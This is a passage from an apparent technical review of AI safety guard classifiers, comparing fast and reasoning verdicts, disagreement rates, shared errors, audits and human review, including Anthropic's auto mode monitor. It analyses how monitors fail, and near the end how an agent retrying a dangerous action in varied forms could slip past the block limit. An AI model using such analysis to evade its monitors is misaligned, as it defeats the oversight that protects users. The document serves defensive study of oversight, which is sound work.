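The full method had the highest F1 in the team's comparison of its own versions. These are the averages for requests:

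| Parameters | Version | F1 | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Without the filtered reasoning examples | 74.09 | 8.53 |
| 3 billion | Without the activation penalty | 80.59 | 8.20 |
| 3 billion | Full method | 80.96 | 8.86 |
| 7 billion | Without the filtered reasoning examples | 75.90 | 9.13 |
| 7 billion | Without the activation penalty | 81.10 | 9.11 |
| 7 billion | Full method | 81.58 | 9.39 |

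The larger ConsisGuard scored 0.8 points higher than the largest GuardReasoner on requests and 0.4 points higher on answers. The two guards started from different base models, so such small gaps are weak evidence about the method.

The consistency scores are a poor guide to accuracy. In the smaller model, the version without the filtered examples was more consistent than the one without the activation penalty, but its F1 was 6.5 points lower. The team also replaced the activation penalty with a standard form of preference training, which teaches a model to favor better outputs over worse ones. This gave the larger model its highest consistency score, 9.65, but its F1 was 80.69, about a point below the full method's.

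Gaps of 0.3 in the consistency score are small, and the paper gives two different scores, 8.02 and 8.39, for what appears to be the same untrained model. The team also used this score to choose the training examples, so a higher score may partly mean that the guard has learned to produce outputs that the judge scores highly.

### One model trained in both modes

NVIDIA's researchers wanted a single guard that could answer with or without reasoning. For *Safety Through Reasoning* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, 2025), they started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the labeled dataset WildGuardMix. DeepSeek-R1 again generated the reasoning, given the correct labels. The team randomly assigned half of the examples to each mode and put a marker in front of every prompt to indicate which mode to use.

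Each example appeared in only one mode, so training never compared the two modes' labels for the same text. Any pressure towards agreement came from the modes' shared weights and labeling standard.

The average F1 scores were:

| Training | Mode tested | Safety benchmarks | Custom policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | Fast | 83.2 | 84.5 |
| Reasoning only | Reasoning | 84.1 | 87.8 |
| Both modes | Fast | 84.7 | 85.5 |
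| Both modes | Reasoning | 84.6 | 86.8 |

Training in both modes improved the fast mode by 1.5 points on the safety benchmarks, even though the model trained on only half as many fast-mode examples. A smaller Gemma model improved by 0.9 points. Fast verdicts can therefore improve even when the model writes out its reasoning during only part of its training.

As with Nemotron, the two modes have nearly equal averages but differ on individual tests. On answers from the Aegis 2.0 test set, the fast mode scored 81.2 and the reasoning mode 75.7. Under a custom policy for games, the fast mode scored 76.5 and the reasoning mode 86.7. Sreedhar and colleagues don't report how often the two modes gave the same text opposite labels, or how often two separately trained models would have disagreed. Their results therefore can't show whether training in both modes reduced disagreement.

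### A second round on hard examples

The same team also used disagreement among a single guard's answers to find difficult training examples. They ran a trained reasoning guard four times on each example in WildGuardMix and counted the correct labels. The guard was right all four times on 85 percent of the examples. If it was right two or three times, the team treated the example as difficult, added an extra copy to the training data and trained the guard again.

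The method compares the reasoning mode with itself. It would therefore never select a text that the reasoning mode always got right and the fast mode always got wrong, although that text might be a very useful example for the fast mode.

The second round raised average F1 by about half a point. That is a small gain, since the score varied by about as much (one standard deviation) when the team trained guards on different random sets of 5,000 examples. Reinforcement learning on the difficult examples lowered the average by 1.1 percent.

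The team didn't count an example as difficult if the guard got it right only once or never. They wanted to separate hard cases from labeling errors, and a guard that keeps contradicting a label may be right. By contrast, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DT-Guard*, ran their guard at Ant Group three times per example and, if it was wrong every time, trained it on written reasoning for the official label. If it was right once or twice, they trained it to prefer its correct outputs.

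Extra training on examples the guard consistently fails can fix a real weakness, but if an example's original label is wrong, the training teaches the guard that error. The DT-Guard team reduced this risk by checking the labels before training. When the language model GLM-5.1 gave a different label from the original, the team ran it three more times. If all three runs gave the same new label, human experts decided whether to accept it.

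### Moving the reasoning into the fast path

*ThinkGuard* (February 2025) uses written reasoning to train a fast label. Wen, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o and a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 write critiques of labeled conversations, again showing them the correct label. They then trained Llama Guard 3 to output the label, the categories of harm and a critique, in that order.

As in YuFeng-XGuard, which has a similar training objective, the model writes the label before the critique, so the critique can't change it. The "slow thinking" in the paper's subtitle therefore happens mostly in the larger models that wrote the training data.

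The team also trained a version on the labels alone. Both versions learned from the BeaverTails dataset, and these are their F1 scores:

| Model | BeaverTails | ToxicChat | OpenAI moderation | WildGuardMix | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, no further training | 64.5 | 43.4 | 77.2 | 72.6 | 64.4 |
| Trained on labels | 83.7 | 56.0 | 75.6 | 73.8 | 72.3 |
| Trained on labels and critiques | 82.3 | 63.5 | 75.4 | 78.7 | 74.8 |

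Adding critiques slightly lowered the score on BeaverTails itself but raised it by 7.5 points on ToxicChat and 4.9 on WildGuardMix. The guard may have learned something about harm from the critiques that carried over to new data, whereas from labels alone it learned more about patterns specific to one dataset.

This seems to conflict with Na's test on the GuardReasoner data, where adding reasoning made no difference. Explanations may help more when labels are scarce, since ThinkGuard had about 15,000 training examples and GuardReasoner had about 127,000. The order also differed, with Na's model reasoning before it gave its label and ThinkGuard explaining afterward.

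Wen and colleagues also tried that order. With 15,000 examples, accuracy on BeaverTails was 81.2 percent with the label first and 78.1 percent with the explanation first. With 9,000 examples, the explanation-first version had the higher F1, 71.0 against 69.9, although they describe the label-first version as consistently better.

Later guards write less reasoning, or none, when classifying. DT-Guard learns from written reasoning but outputs only the user's intent, the category of harm and the label. REALGUARD gives three safety labels. Liu and colleagues trained it by replacing the written reasoning with internal states, one label at a time, until the guard no longer needed the text.

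A guard can learn from another guard's reasoning without repeating all of its mistakes. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, LR-GUARD learned to reconstruct ARBITER's arguments and beat ARBITER at classification in most of the tests. But an operator who replaces a slow guard with a fast one trained on its reasoning no longer has a second verdict to compare.

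### Keeping the disagreement as a label

Alibaba's Qwen Team used disagreement between differently trained models to create a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the policy (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025).

The team split its training data in half. It trained a strict model and a loose one on the first half by changing the proportions of safe and unsafe examples. Both models then labeled the second half, and the team marked a text as controversial if the two labels conflicted. It repeated the process with the halves swapped, so that no model labeled its own training data. A larger model later helped correct errors in the labels.

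The technical report contradicts itself about which training mix produces which model. It first says that extra safe examples make a model more permissive, as one would expect, but later says that the strict model was trained on extra safe examples. The team probably swapped the two mixes in one of the descriptions. Either way, "controversial" marks texts whose label depends on the training mix.

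Qwen3Guard writes no reasoning, so this is a disagreement between two fast paths. The strict and loose models are similar to one guard with two thresholds, and controversial texts are roughly those with scores between the two. An operator can treat them as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The report compares both modes with a version of the guard that had only two labels:

| Test set | F1 with two labels | Strict mode | Loose mode |
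|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI moderation | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| WildGuard | 87.7 | 88.5 | 84.5 |

The third label helps a lot if the operator picks the right mode, but the wrong mode can be worse than having no third label. On Aegis, loose mode scored almost 11 points lower than the two-label guard. The comparison also favors the third label because the two-label guard had only one setting, and moving its threshold might have produced some of the same gain.

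DT-Guard has a similar label, "borderline", which the team gave to a text when GLM-5.1 disagreed with the original label and its three further runs were split. Borderline texts made up 5.5 percent of the final training data. The split votes show that one model's judgment was unstable, which can happen because a text is ambiguous or because the model is bad at judging it.

### What a higher agreement rate can hide

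The case against relying on trained agreement has four steps:

1. The two paths can make different mistakes, so a disagreement tells the operator that one of them is wrong.
2. Training can remove a disagreement by correcting the path that was wrong, or by teaching the path that was right to copy the mistake.
3. Both changes raise the agreement rate by the same amount.
4. A higher agreement rate therefore doesn't show that the guard has become more accurate.

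The argument matters less if the paths already share most of their mistakes. If a reasoning guard's verdict is fixed before it writes anything, as Na suspects, the slow path mostly repeats the fast one, and training them to agree removes little independence. The paths are more independent when they use different models or different information, as Anthropic's probe and classifier do.

Copying can also affect text-label contradictions. In the email example, the guard's reasoning mentioned the unauthorized access, but its label was "safe". Training could correct the label, or it could teach the guard to omit that remark and keep the label. ConsisGuard's judge would rate the label as more consistent with the reasoning in both cases. But in the second case the request still gets through, and an auditor no longer has the sentence that would have exposed the mistake.

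A hypothetical test with 1,000 labeled cases shows how different outcomes can have the same agreement rate. The last three columns are possible results of training:

| | Before training | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes copied | Some of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast path wrong | 80 | 35 | 80 | 60 |
| Slow path wrong | 80 | 35 | 80 | 60 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 30 | 75 | 55 |
| Paths disagree | 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

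Agreement rises from 90 to 99 percent in all three. The developer can use the labeled cases to tell them apart, as long as those cases were kept out of training. Each path's accuracy rises from 92 to 96.5 percent if training corrects mistakes, but stays at 92 percent if one path copies the other. The labels also need to come from a source other than the slow path, or copying the slow path would look like an improvement.

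Accuracy alone can still mislead when training does some of each. In the last column, both paths are more accurate than before, at 94 percent. But suppose the operator sends every disagreement to a reviewer who always decides correctly. The only mistakes left are those that both paths make. These have risen from 30 to 55, although the reviewer has far less work. To notice the increase, the developer has to count these shared mistakes before and after training.

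All of the studies in this comparison report accuracy on labeled test sets, but only some can say what training did to the fast path:

| Study | Accuracy check | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| *ConsisGuard* | Yes, on ten benchmarks | The label after reasoning, with and without parts of the method |
| *Safety Through Reasoning* | Yes, for each mode | Training in both modes with training on labels or reasoning alone |
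| *ThinkGuard* | Yes, on four datasets | Training with critiques and without them |
| *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* | Yes, on requests and answers | The guard with and without the "controversial" label |

The NVIDIA and ThinkGuard results are the most useful here because both show a fast path labeling more accurately than one trained on labels alone. Training must therefore have corrected more of the fast path's mistakes than it added. ConsisGuard has no separate fast label, so its results show only that the label given after the reasoning improved.

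None of these three papers counts the mistakes that a fast and a slow path share. ConsisGuard and ThinkGuard would each need a second verdict to do so. Sreedhar and colleagues ran both modes on the same test sets, so they could count the shared mistakes from their existing outputs.

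## What a disagreement tells an overseer

With only two possible labels, opposite verdicts mean that exactly one path is wrong. This links the disagreement rate, which an overseer can observe, to the mistakes that both paths make, which nobody can count without correct labels. Let *e*<sub>fast</sub> and *e*<sub>slow</sub> be the shares of cases that each path gets wrong, and let *b* be the share that both get wrong. The fast path alone is wrong on *e*<sub>fast</sub> − *b* of the cases and the slow path alone on *e*<sub>slow</sub> − *b*, so the disagreement rate *D* is

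$$D = e_{\text{fast}} + e_{\text{slow}} - 2b$$

Suppose the fast path is wrong on 10 percent of cases, the slow path is wrong on 6 percent, and they disagree on 8 percent. Then *b* is (10 + 6 − 8) / 2, or 4 percent. In those cases both paths give the same wrong label, and nothing in the output shows it. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on only 0.6 percent of cases, and they would disagree on 14.8 percent. The actual disagreement rate is lower only because the paths share more mistakes, so an overseer has no reason to be reassured by it.

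This limits what an overseer can gain by reviewing disagreements. In the example, the paths disagree on eight of 100 cases, and the slow path is right in six of those. A reviewer who settles all eight correctly reduces the error rate from the slow path's 6 percent to 4 percent. Any further improvement has to come from cases where the paths agree.

An overseer with no labels learns even less. A disagreement rate of 8 percent means the two error rates add up to at least 8 percent, so at least one path has an error rate of 4 percent or more. It sets no useful upper limit on either error rate, because both paths could be wrong every time they agree.

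The equation counts misses and false alarms equally. Most mistakes in ordinary traffic are false alarms, so an overseer who cares mainly about misses should apply the equation only to harmful cases, using miss rates. The equation also assumes that each case has a correct label, which isn't always true under a vague policy.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Under some conditions, an overseer can estimate the error rate from the disagreement rate. In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2022) trained the same neural network twice on the same data, changing only the randomness in training. On new, unlabeled data, the two networks disagreed on about the same share of cases as each got wrong.

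By the equation above, this happens when two equally accurate networks share half of their mistakes. Jiang and colleagues proved that it happens, on average, if the networks are well calibrated as a group. For example, 70 percent of such networks might label each request in a set "unsafe", and 70 percent of those requests might really be unsafe. A network picked at random would then be wrong 42 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7), and two networks picked at random would disagree equally often.

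A guard's fast and slow paths aren't random draws from one training process, so they won't necessarily share half of their mistakes. In the earlier example where training made one path reproduce the other's mistakes, each path was wrong on 8 percent of cases, but the two disagreed on only 1 percent. An overseer who took the disagreement rate as the error rate would underestimate the error rate by a factor of eight.

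Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often language models make the same mistakes. They paired up 15 open models and had both models in each pair judge the same factual claims, using either the models' answers or linear probes on their activations. If the two models accept shares *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> of the false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, the share of false claims that both accept is

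$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The first term is the overlap that independent mistakes would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. With probes, both models accepted about 9 percent of the false claims, and each term accounted for roughly half of that. Disagreement exposed only about 40 percent of the more accurate probe's mistakes.

Using models from different developers did little to reduce shared mistakes. With one type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26 when the models came from different families, but shared mistakes fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With the other type, shared mistakes didn't fall.

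Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove, without labels, that two models share some mistakes. A model that accepts both that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72 must be wrong about one of them. If two models both accept both statements, they share a mistake. An overseer could try the same with a guard by asking whether a request breaks the policy and, separately, whether it complies. This gives only a minimum count of shared mistakes, because two paths that both answer both questions wrongly are as consistent as two paths that answer them correctly.

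### What an overturned flag is worth

For example, Anthropic has published error rates for both the fast filter and the full system in Claude Code's auto mode. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a million actions include 1,000 dangerous ones. The fast filter misses 6.6 percent of these, or 66, and the full system misses 17 percent, or 170, so the reasoning stage must have cleared the other 104. Of the 999,000 harmless actions, the fast filter flags 8.5 percent, or 84,915, and the full system blocks 0.4 percent, or 3,996, so the reasoning stage clears 80,919.

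| | Dangerous | Harmless | Share that is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter passes | 66 | 914,085 | 0.007% |
| Fast filter flags, reasoning overturns | 104 | 80,919 | 0.13% |
| Fast filter flags, reasoning upholds | 830 | 3,996 | 17% |
| All actions | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |

An overseer who reviewed every overturned flag would find about one dangerous action in 780, barely better than the one in 1,000 they would find by reviewing actions at random. An action flagged by the fast filter is about 11 times as likely to be dangerous as a random one, but nearly all of that increase disappears if the reasoning stage then clears it. When the reasoning stage upholds the flag, about one in six actions is dangerous.

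Overturned flags are still the best place to look for misses. They contain 104 of the 170 dangerous actions that get through. The other 66 are among more than 900,000 passes, so finding one would take about 13,900 reviews.

The figure of 780 nearly equals the earlier break-even point for letting the reasoning stage overrule the fast filter, because both are based on how many harmless actions the reasoning stage clears compared with dangerous ones. It is uncertain for the same reasons: the assumed base rate, the small sample of real dangerous actions and the treatment of all test traffic as harmless. If only one action in 10,000 is dangerous, a reviewer finds about one dangerous action per 7,800 overturned flags. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognizes every dangerous action.

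Other pairs of paths can give very different results. In the earlier example of 10,000 requests, about one in 60 requests that only the fast path flagged was harmful, compared with about one in 21 that only the slow path flagged.

### Disagreement compared with a borderline score

The fast path's own score is another warning sign, and it takes less compute than checking for disagreement because the slow path doesn't have to run. A score close to the threshold means that a small change could have reversed the label. But if the fast path gives a harmless request a score of 0.99, the score gives no warning, and only a second verdict could reveal the mistake. If both paths wrongly flag a request that the fast path scored at 0.52, there is no disagreement to notice, so the score is the only warning.

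Three recent papers compare a model's confidence with some form of second opinion. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) used 142,658 online comments, each rated by several people, to test a fast model that outputs only probabilities. The study compared how close the model's toxicity score was to 0.5 with how undecided the model was on six narrower questions, such as whether the comment was a threat or an insult.

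Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, prompted one small model to act as five moderators with different priorities, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. They compared a single moderator's stated confidence with how evenly the five votes split. For a second opinion, Gorbett (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured how surprising one model's answer was to another model.

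The table gives the chance that each signal ranks a case the researchers were looking for above one they weren't. Random guessing scores 0.5.

| Study | Cases to find | Model's own confidence | Second opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yadav | Comments that people dispute | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Wawer and Chudziak | Comments that people dispute | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Gorbett | Wrong answers to exam questions | 0.59 | 0.73 |

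Wawer and Chudziak's signal improved to 0.72 when they also used the similarity of the moderators' written reasons. They were most interested in cases where the reasons were alike but the votes differed, which may indicate a conflict of values that a better model wouldn't resolve.

The second opinion did better in all three studies, but none compared a guard's fast score with its own slow verdict. Two also looked for comments that people dispute, which aren't necessarily the ones a model gets wrong. In Yadav's experiment, the advantage of the narrower questions disappeared on a different set of comments, and the ranking reversed when the goal was to reduce the harm from wrong decisions.

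For that test, Yadav set the penalty at 5 for leaving up a toxic comment, 1 for removing a harmless one and 0.5 for asking a person. If half of the raters call a comment toxic, removing it automatically has an expected penalty of 0.5, the same as asking a person, so a review has no advantage. Reviews are most useful near the threshold where leaving the comment up and removing it have the same expected penalty, which is a one-in-six probability that the comment is toxic. The model was so overconfident that a score of 0.5, where its confidence is lowest, corresponded to a real probability of about 0.24, not far from that threshold. Its raw confidence therefore worked well partly by luck. An operator with calibrated probabilities should measure the distance from the threshold directly.

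A borderline score also doesn't show whether the slow path would do any better. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a small and a large version of Llama Guard 3, neither of which writes reasoning. The task was to find the cases where the small guard was wrong and the large one right. The small guard's uncertainty had an average F1 of 0.35 out of 1, compared with 0.50 for a router trained on the small guard's internal state. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026) makes the same criticism of cascades that escalate whatever a probe is unsure about.

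On one of their test sets, Lee and colleagues calculated the result of a perfect router, which uses the large guard's verdict only where it corrects the small guard's. The large guard corrected the small one in 5.3 percent of cases, and the router reached an F1 of 81.5, against 67.0 for the small guard alone and 70.9 for the large one. The router's only mistakes are those that both guards make, so a reviewer who settles disagreements between these two guards could not score above 81.5.

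An overseer can use both disagreement and low confidence to choose cases for human review. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), which benchmarks AI agents that use tools over long tasks, sends a case to a person if its automated judges disagree materially or their confidence is too low. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and Ben-Porat (2026) trained a separate model that uses token probabilities and other signs of uncertainty to decide when content moderation needs a person. If the slower model also gives a score, that score is less useful than the fast classifier's for finding borderline cases, because reasoning tends to push scores towards 0 or 1.

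### Choosing cases to review and label

A review queue should account for how much harm a wrong verdict would do, as well as how likely the verdict is to be wrong. Suppose 5 percent of auto mode's overturned flags concern irreversible actions, and that this 5 percent includes half of the dangerous actions among all overturned flags. Reviewing only the irreversible actions would take about 4,050 reviews per million actions and find 52 dangerous ones, or one in every 78 reviewed. The 5 percent and the half are invented, but an operator could measure both.

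In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) analyzed systems in which people review every case that scores between two thresholds. Widening the range between the thresholds adds cases that the classifier is more likely to have judged correctly, so the benefit of extra reviews usually shrinks and at some point becomes small.

Disagreements can also help a developer choose which cases to label for training. This idea goes back to *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992). The method draws a committee of models at random from all those that fit the labels collected so far. It then selects for labeling an input on which they disagree, so that either label rules out many of the remaining candidates. In the simple settings the paper analyzed, the error fell exponentially with the number of labels, much faster than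 with randomly chosen inputs.

The method depends on reliable labels and on the right rule being among the candidates. If every committee member is wrong about the same input, they agree on it, so the method never selects it for labeling. A guard's two paths also make a poor committee in Seung's sense, because there are only two and they weren't drawn at random. A guard developer can more realistically expect a gain like the half point that Sreedhar and colleagues got by training on cases where repeated runs disagreed.

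Labels collected this way also give a biased estimate of accuracy. In the example at the start of this section, the slow path is right on 94 percent of all cases but on only 75 percent of the disagreements. A developer who needs an error rate has to label a random sample as well.

### Watching for a change in the rate

A sudden change in the disagreement rate can be a sign that the traffic or one of the models has changed. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents D3M, a monitoring method that uses disagreement between models to detect when a deployed model is getting worse. D3M is also meant to avoid raising an alarm when the data change harmlessly. The paper tests it on images and healthcare data.

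In a cascade like auto mode, however, an overseer can learn almost nothing about how common dangerous actions are from the rate of overturned flags. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the reasoning stage overturns flags on 8.102 percent of all actions. If the number of dangerous actions doubles, that rate becomes 8.105 percent, a change no overseer would notice. The rate of upheld flags rises much more, from 0.48 to 0.57 percent. Over 100,000 actions, that is about 83 more blocks, which is more than chance would normally produce.

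The overturn rate is better at revealing changes in the models. If an update makes the fast filter more cautious, so that it flags 10 percent of harmless actions instead of 8.5, the reasoning stage will probably overturn many more flags. But a new kind of harmless request could have the same effect. To tell these causes apart, the overseer can regularly run both stages on a fixed set of labeled cases. If the overturn rate changes on those cases too, a model or its settings must have changed.

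A falling disagreement rate may be a bad sign, for example when one system starts to copy the other's mistakes. A new jailbreak that gets past both systems produces no disagreement.

### Errors that thinking doesn't correct

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, studied a mistake in judging evidence that language models make with or without written reasoning. The study was not about safety. Six models read a workplace conversation in which four sources gave different estimates of a figure such as a company's customer retention rate. In some versions, an analyst who disagreed with the others reported a 95 percent confidence interval of 48.97 to 49.03 percent from a sample of 2,400, which is too small to give such a precise result.

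When asked to review the analyst's claim on its own, each of the six models identified the impossible interval at least 95 percent of the time. In the group conversation, they mostly failed to use this ability. Across three subject areas, a source with impossible statistics gained about 74 percent as much extra influence as one with valid statistics.

Pradhan and Goley found the same pattern whether or not the models reasoned before answering. Their tests of one model's internal states indicated that the error was present before reasoning began. They caution that this early state is enough to produce the mistake but may not drive the answer after long reasoning.

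A guard could have a similar weakness. Suppose a user asks how to make a toxin and cites an ethics approval whose number and date can't both be right. If the official tone leads both paths to label the request "safe", the overseer has no disagreement to review, and the agreement makes the wrong verdict look more reliable.

An overseer who searched the written reasoning for doubts could still find some cases that a comparison of labels would miss. In the customer retention scenario, the five models whose reasoning was available questioned the statistic in 12 to 29 percent of their reasoning texts, and in 48 to 77 percent of those texts they endorsed the source anyway. But in a marketing scenario, where spotting the flaw takes specialist knowledge, no model questioned the statistic in more than about 5 percent of its texts.

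Pradhan and Goley also told the models to check the statistics. Some models then trusted impossible statistics less, but they trusted valid ones less too. In a guard, this would amount to a stricter threshold.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compares fast and slow judges more directly, though in grading text. It examines the 84 most confident errors of Jev, a fast model that outputs only probabilities. On those cases, three language models that reason before answering gave the same wrong answer in 96.0 percent of their verdicts, compared with the 50.3 percent expected if the errors were independent. For a second fast model, the figures were 86.5 and 47.9 percent.

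Some of these "errors" may be disputed labels, because the human graders often disagreed on the same cases. Cascades from Jev to a reasoning model saved money but were at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge, even when the researchers chose the threshold using the correct answers. A second verdict would have helped least on the cases the fast model was surest about, which it would never have passed on.

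Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between accurate models, and between models that share a developer or architecture. A single guard with a reasoning switch uses the same weights in both modes. Ri and colleagues also found that, for refusals, the outcome rarely changes after the first fifth of the thinking.

Running the same model many times doesn't reveal shared errors either. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed 50 answers per question from GPT-4.1, now an old model, on very difficult science questions. When at least 80 percent of the answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48 percent of the time. Newer models get far more of these questions right, but they can still give the same wrong answer repeatedly.

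### Auditing what both paths pass

Running the slow path on a random sample of requests that the fast classifier passed reveals only the misses that the slow path catches. To find misses that both paths share, a person has to judge the whole sample, including the requests that both paths pass.

Such audits need large samples. If one in about 13,900 passed actions is dangerous, a sample of 10,000 has roughly an even chance of containing none. If the auditor finds none, the overseer can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate is below three in 10,000, which is four times the rate in the example. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 reviews with no dangerous actions.

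The overseer can sample more heavily near the threshold and among irreversible actions. Part of the sample should still be completely random, because the most worrying shared mistakes may be the ones both paths make with high confidence.

Auditors miss some dangerous actions too. To estimate how many, an overseer can plant known dangerous actions in the sample, much as Anthropic did with its testers. If the auditors catch half of the planted actions and also find two real ones, the sample probably contained about four real ones. The planted actions need to be as hard to spot as the real ones, or the estimate will be too low.

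Once an audit finds a miss, the developer needs to know why it happened, because the repair depends on the cause. *PinSieve* (2026), which describes a system for checking content quality, sorts misses from its audits by cause, including badly calibrated scores, errors of perception and ambiguous policies. A developer might move the threshold to fix badly calibrated scores and retrain the model to fix errors of perception, but an ambiguous policy needs rewriting.

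### Who settles the case

All of these uses require someone to decide which path was right. People are the obvious choice, but they may be less accurate than the paths they are judging. In the August 2026 study of 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic also ran auto mode on the dangerous commands that it had planted. The testers caught 13.6 percent of them and auto mode caught 89 percent. Auto mode alone blocked 800, and the testers alone blocked six. The other two groups follow by subtraction:

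| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Because every command was dangerous, the equation for disagreements works with miss rates. The testers missed 86.4 percent of the commands, auto mode missed 11.0 percent, and both missed the same 10.4 percent, so they disagreed on 76.5 percent. Blocking every command that either one refused would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The gain is small because the testers refused only 5 percent of the commands that auto mode allowed, compared with 15 percent of those it blocked.

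Anthropic ran this study on its own product and used it to justify making auto mode the default. The study reports no false positive rate for the comparison, which matters because a check that blocked every command would have caught 100 percent. The testers were also in the middle of coding tasks, so a person whose only job is to review disputed actions would probably do better.

Even so, the results suggest that the earlier review figures were optimistic. A reviewer who recognized only 13.6 percent of dangerous actions would have to check about 5,700 overturned flags to catch one. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, but auto mode's real misses are harder for an outsider to judge because they usually depend on what the user meant to allow.

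People may pay more attention when they have fewer and larger decisions to make. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the agent's plans but only 3 percent of its permission prompts. Some of the rejected plans must have been turned down over software design rather than danger, but the rejections show that users don't approve everything automatically.

In BLINDSPOT, reviewers get the user's objective, the relevant rule, the disputed steps, and the state of the system before and after those steps. They also get each judge's label and confidence, with a summary of why the judges disagree. Since explanations can sway reviewers, it may be better to show the labels and the summary only after the reviewer has reached a first verdict.

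*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) suggests that when the automatic monitor can't determine the outcome, it should send the case to a person and state what evidence is missing. This would suit many of auto mode's consent errors. If the monitor can't tell whether the user meant to include remote branches, for example, the user can answer in a few seconds, while a professional reviewer could only guess. The paper's experiment had only 20 participants per interface, so it gives little evidence about which way of presenting a case works best.

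Anthropic's auto mode now has a category of actions that the classifier is designed never to approve, including sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

In auto mode, Claude Code also goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. If nobody is there, as in an automated script, it ends the session. Isolated false alarms would rarely reach either limit. At a false positive rate of 0.4 percent, a session would need about 5,000 checked actions to reach 20 wrongful blocks. Three in a row would be extremely unlikely unless the agent kept retrying something the classifier had misjudged.

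The fallback gives less protection against an agent that keeps trying a dangerous action in different ways. If each attempt had an independent 83 percent chance of being caught, auto mode would block three in a row only 57 percent of the time. In the other 43 percent, at least one attempt would get through before the user was asked. Real attempts resemble one another, so the classifier probably catches or misses several together. Anthropic also instructs the agent to look for a safer method after a block.

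Only upheld flags count towards these limits. If the reasoning stage keeps clearing an agent's flagged actions, the system never consults the user, however many flags the fast filter raises. Counting overturned flags in the same way wouldn't work, because an agent doing harmless work would reach 20 overturned flags after about 250 checked actions.
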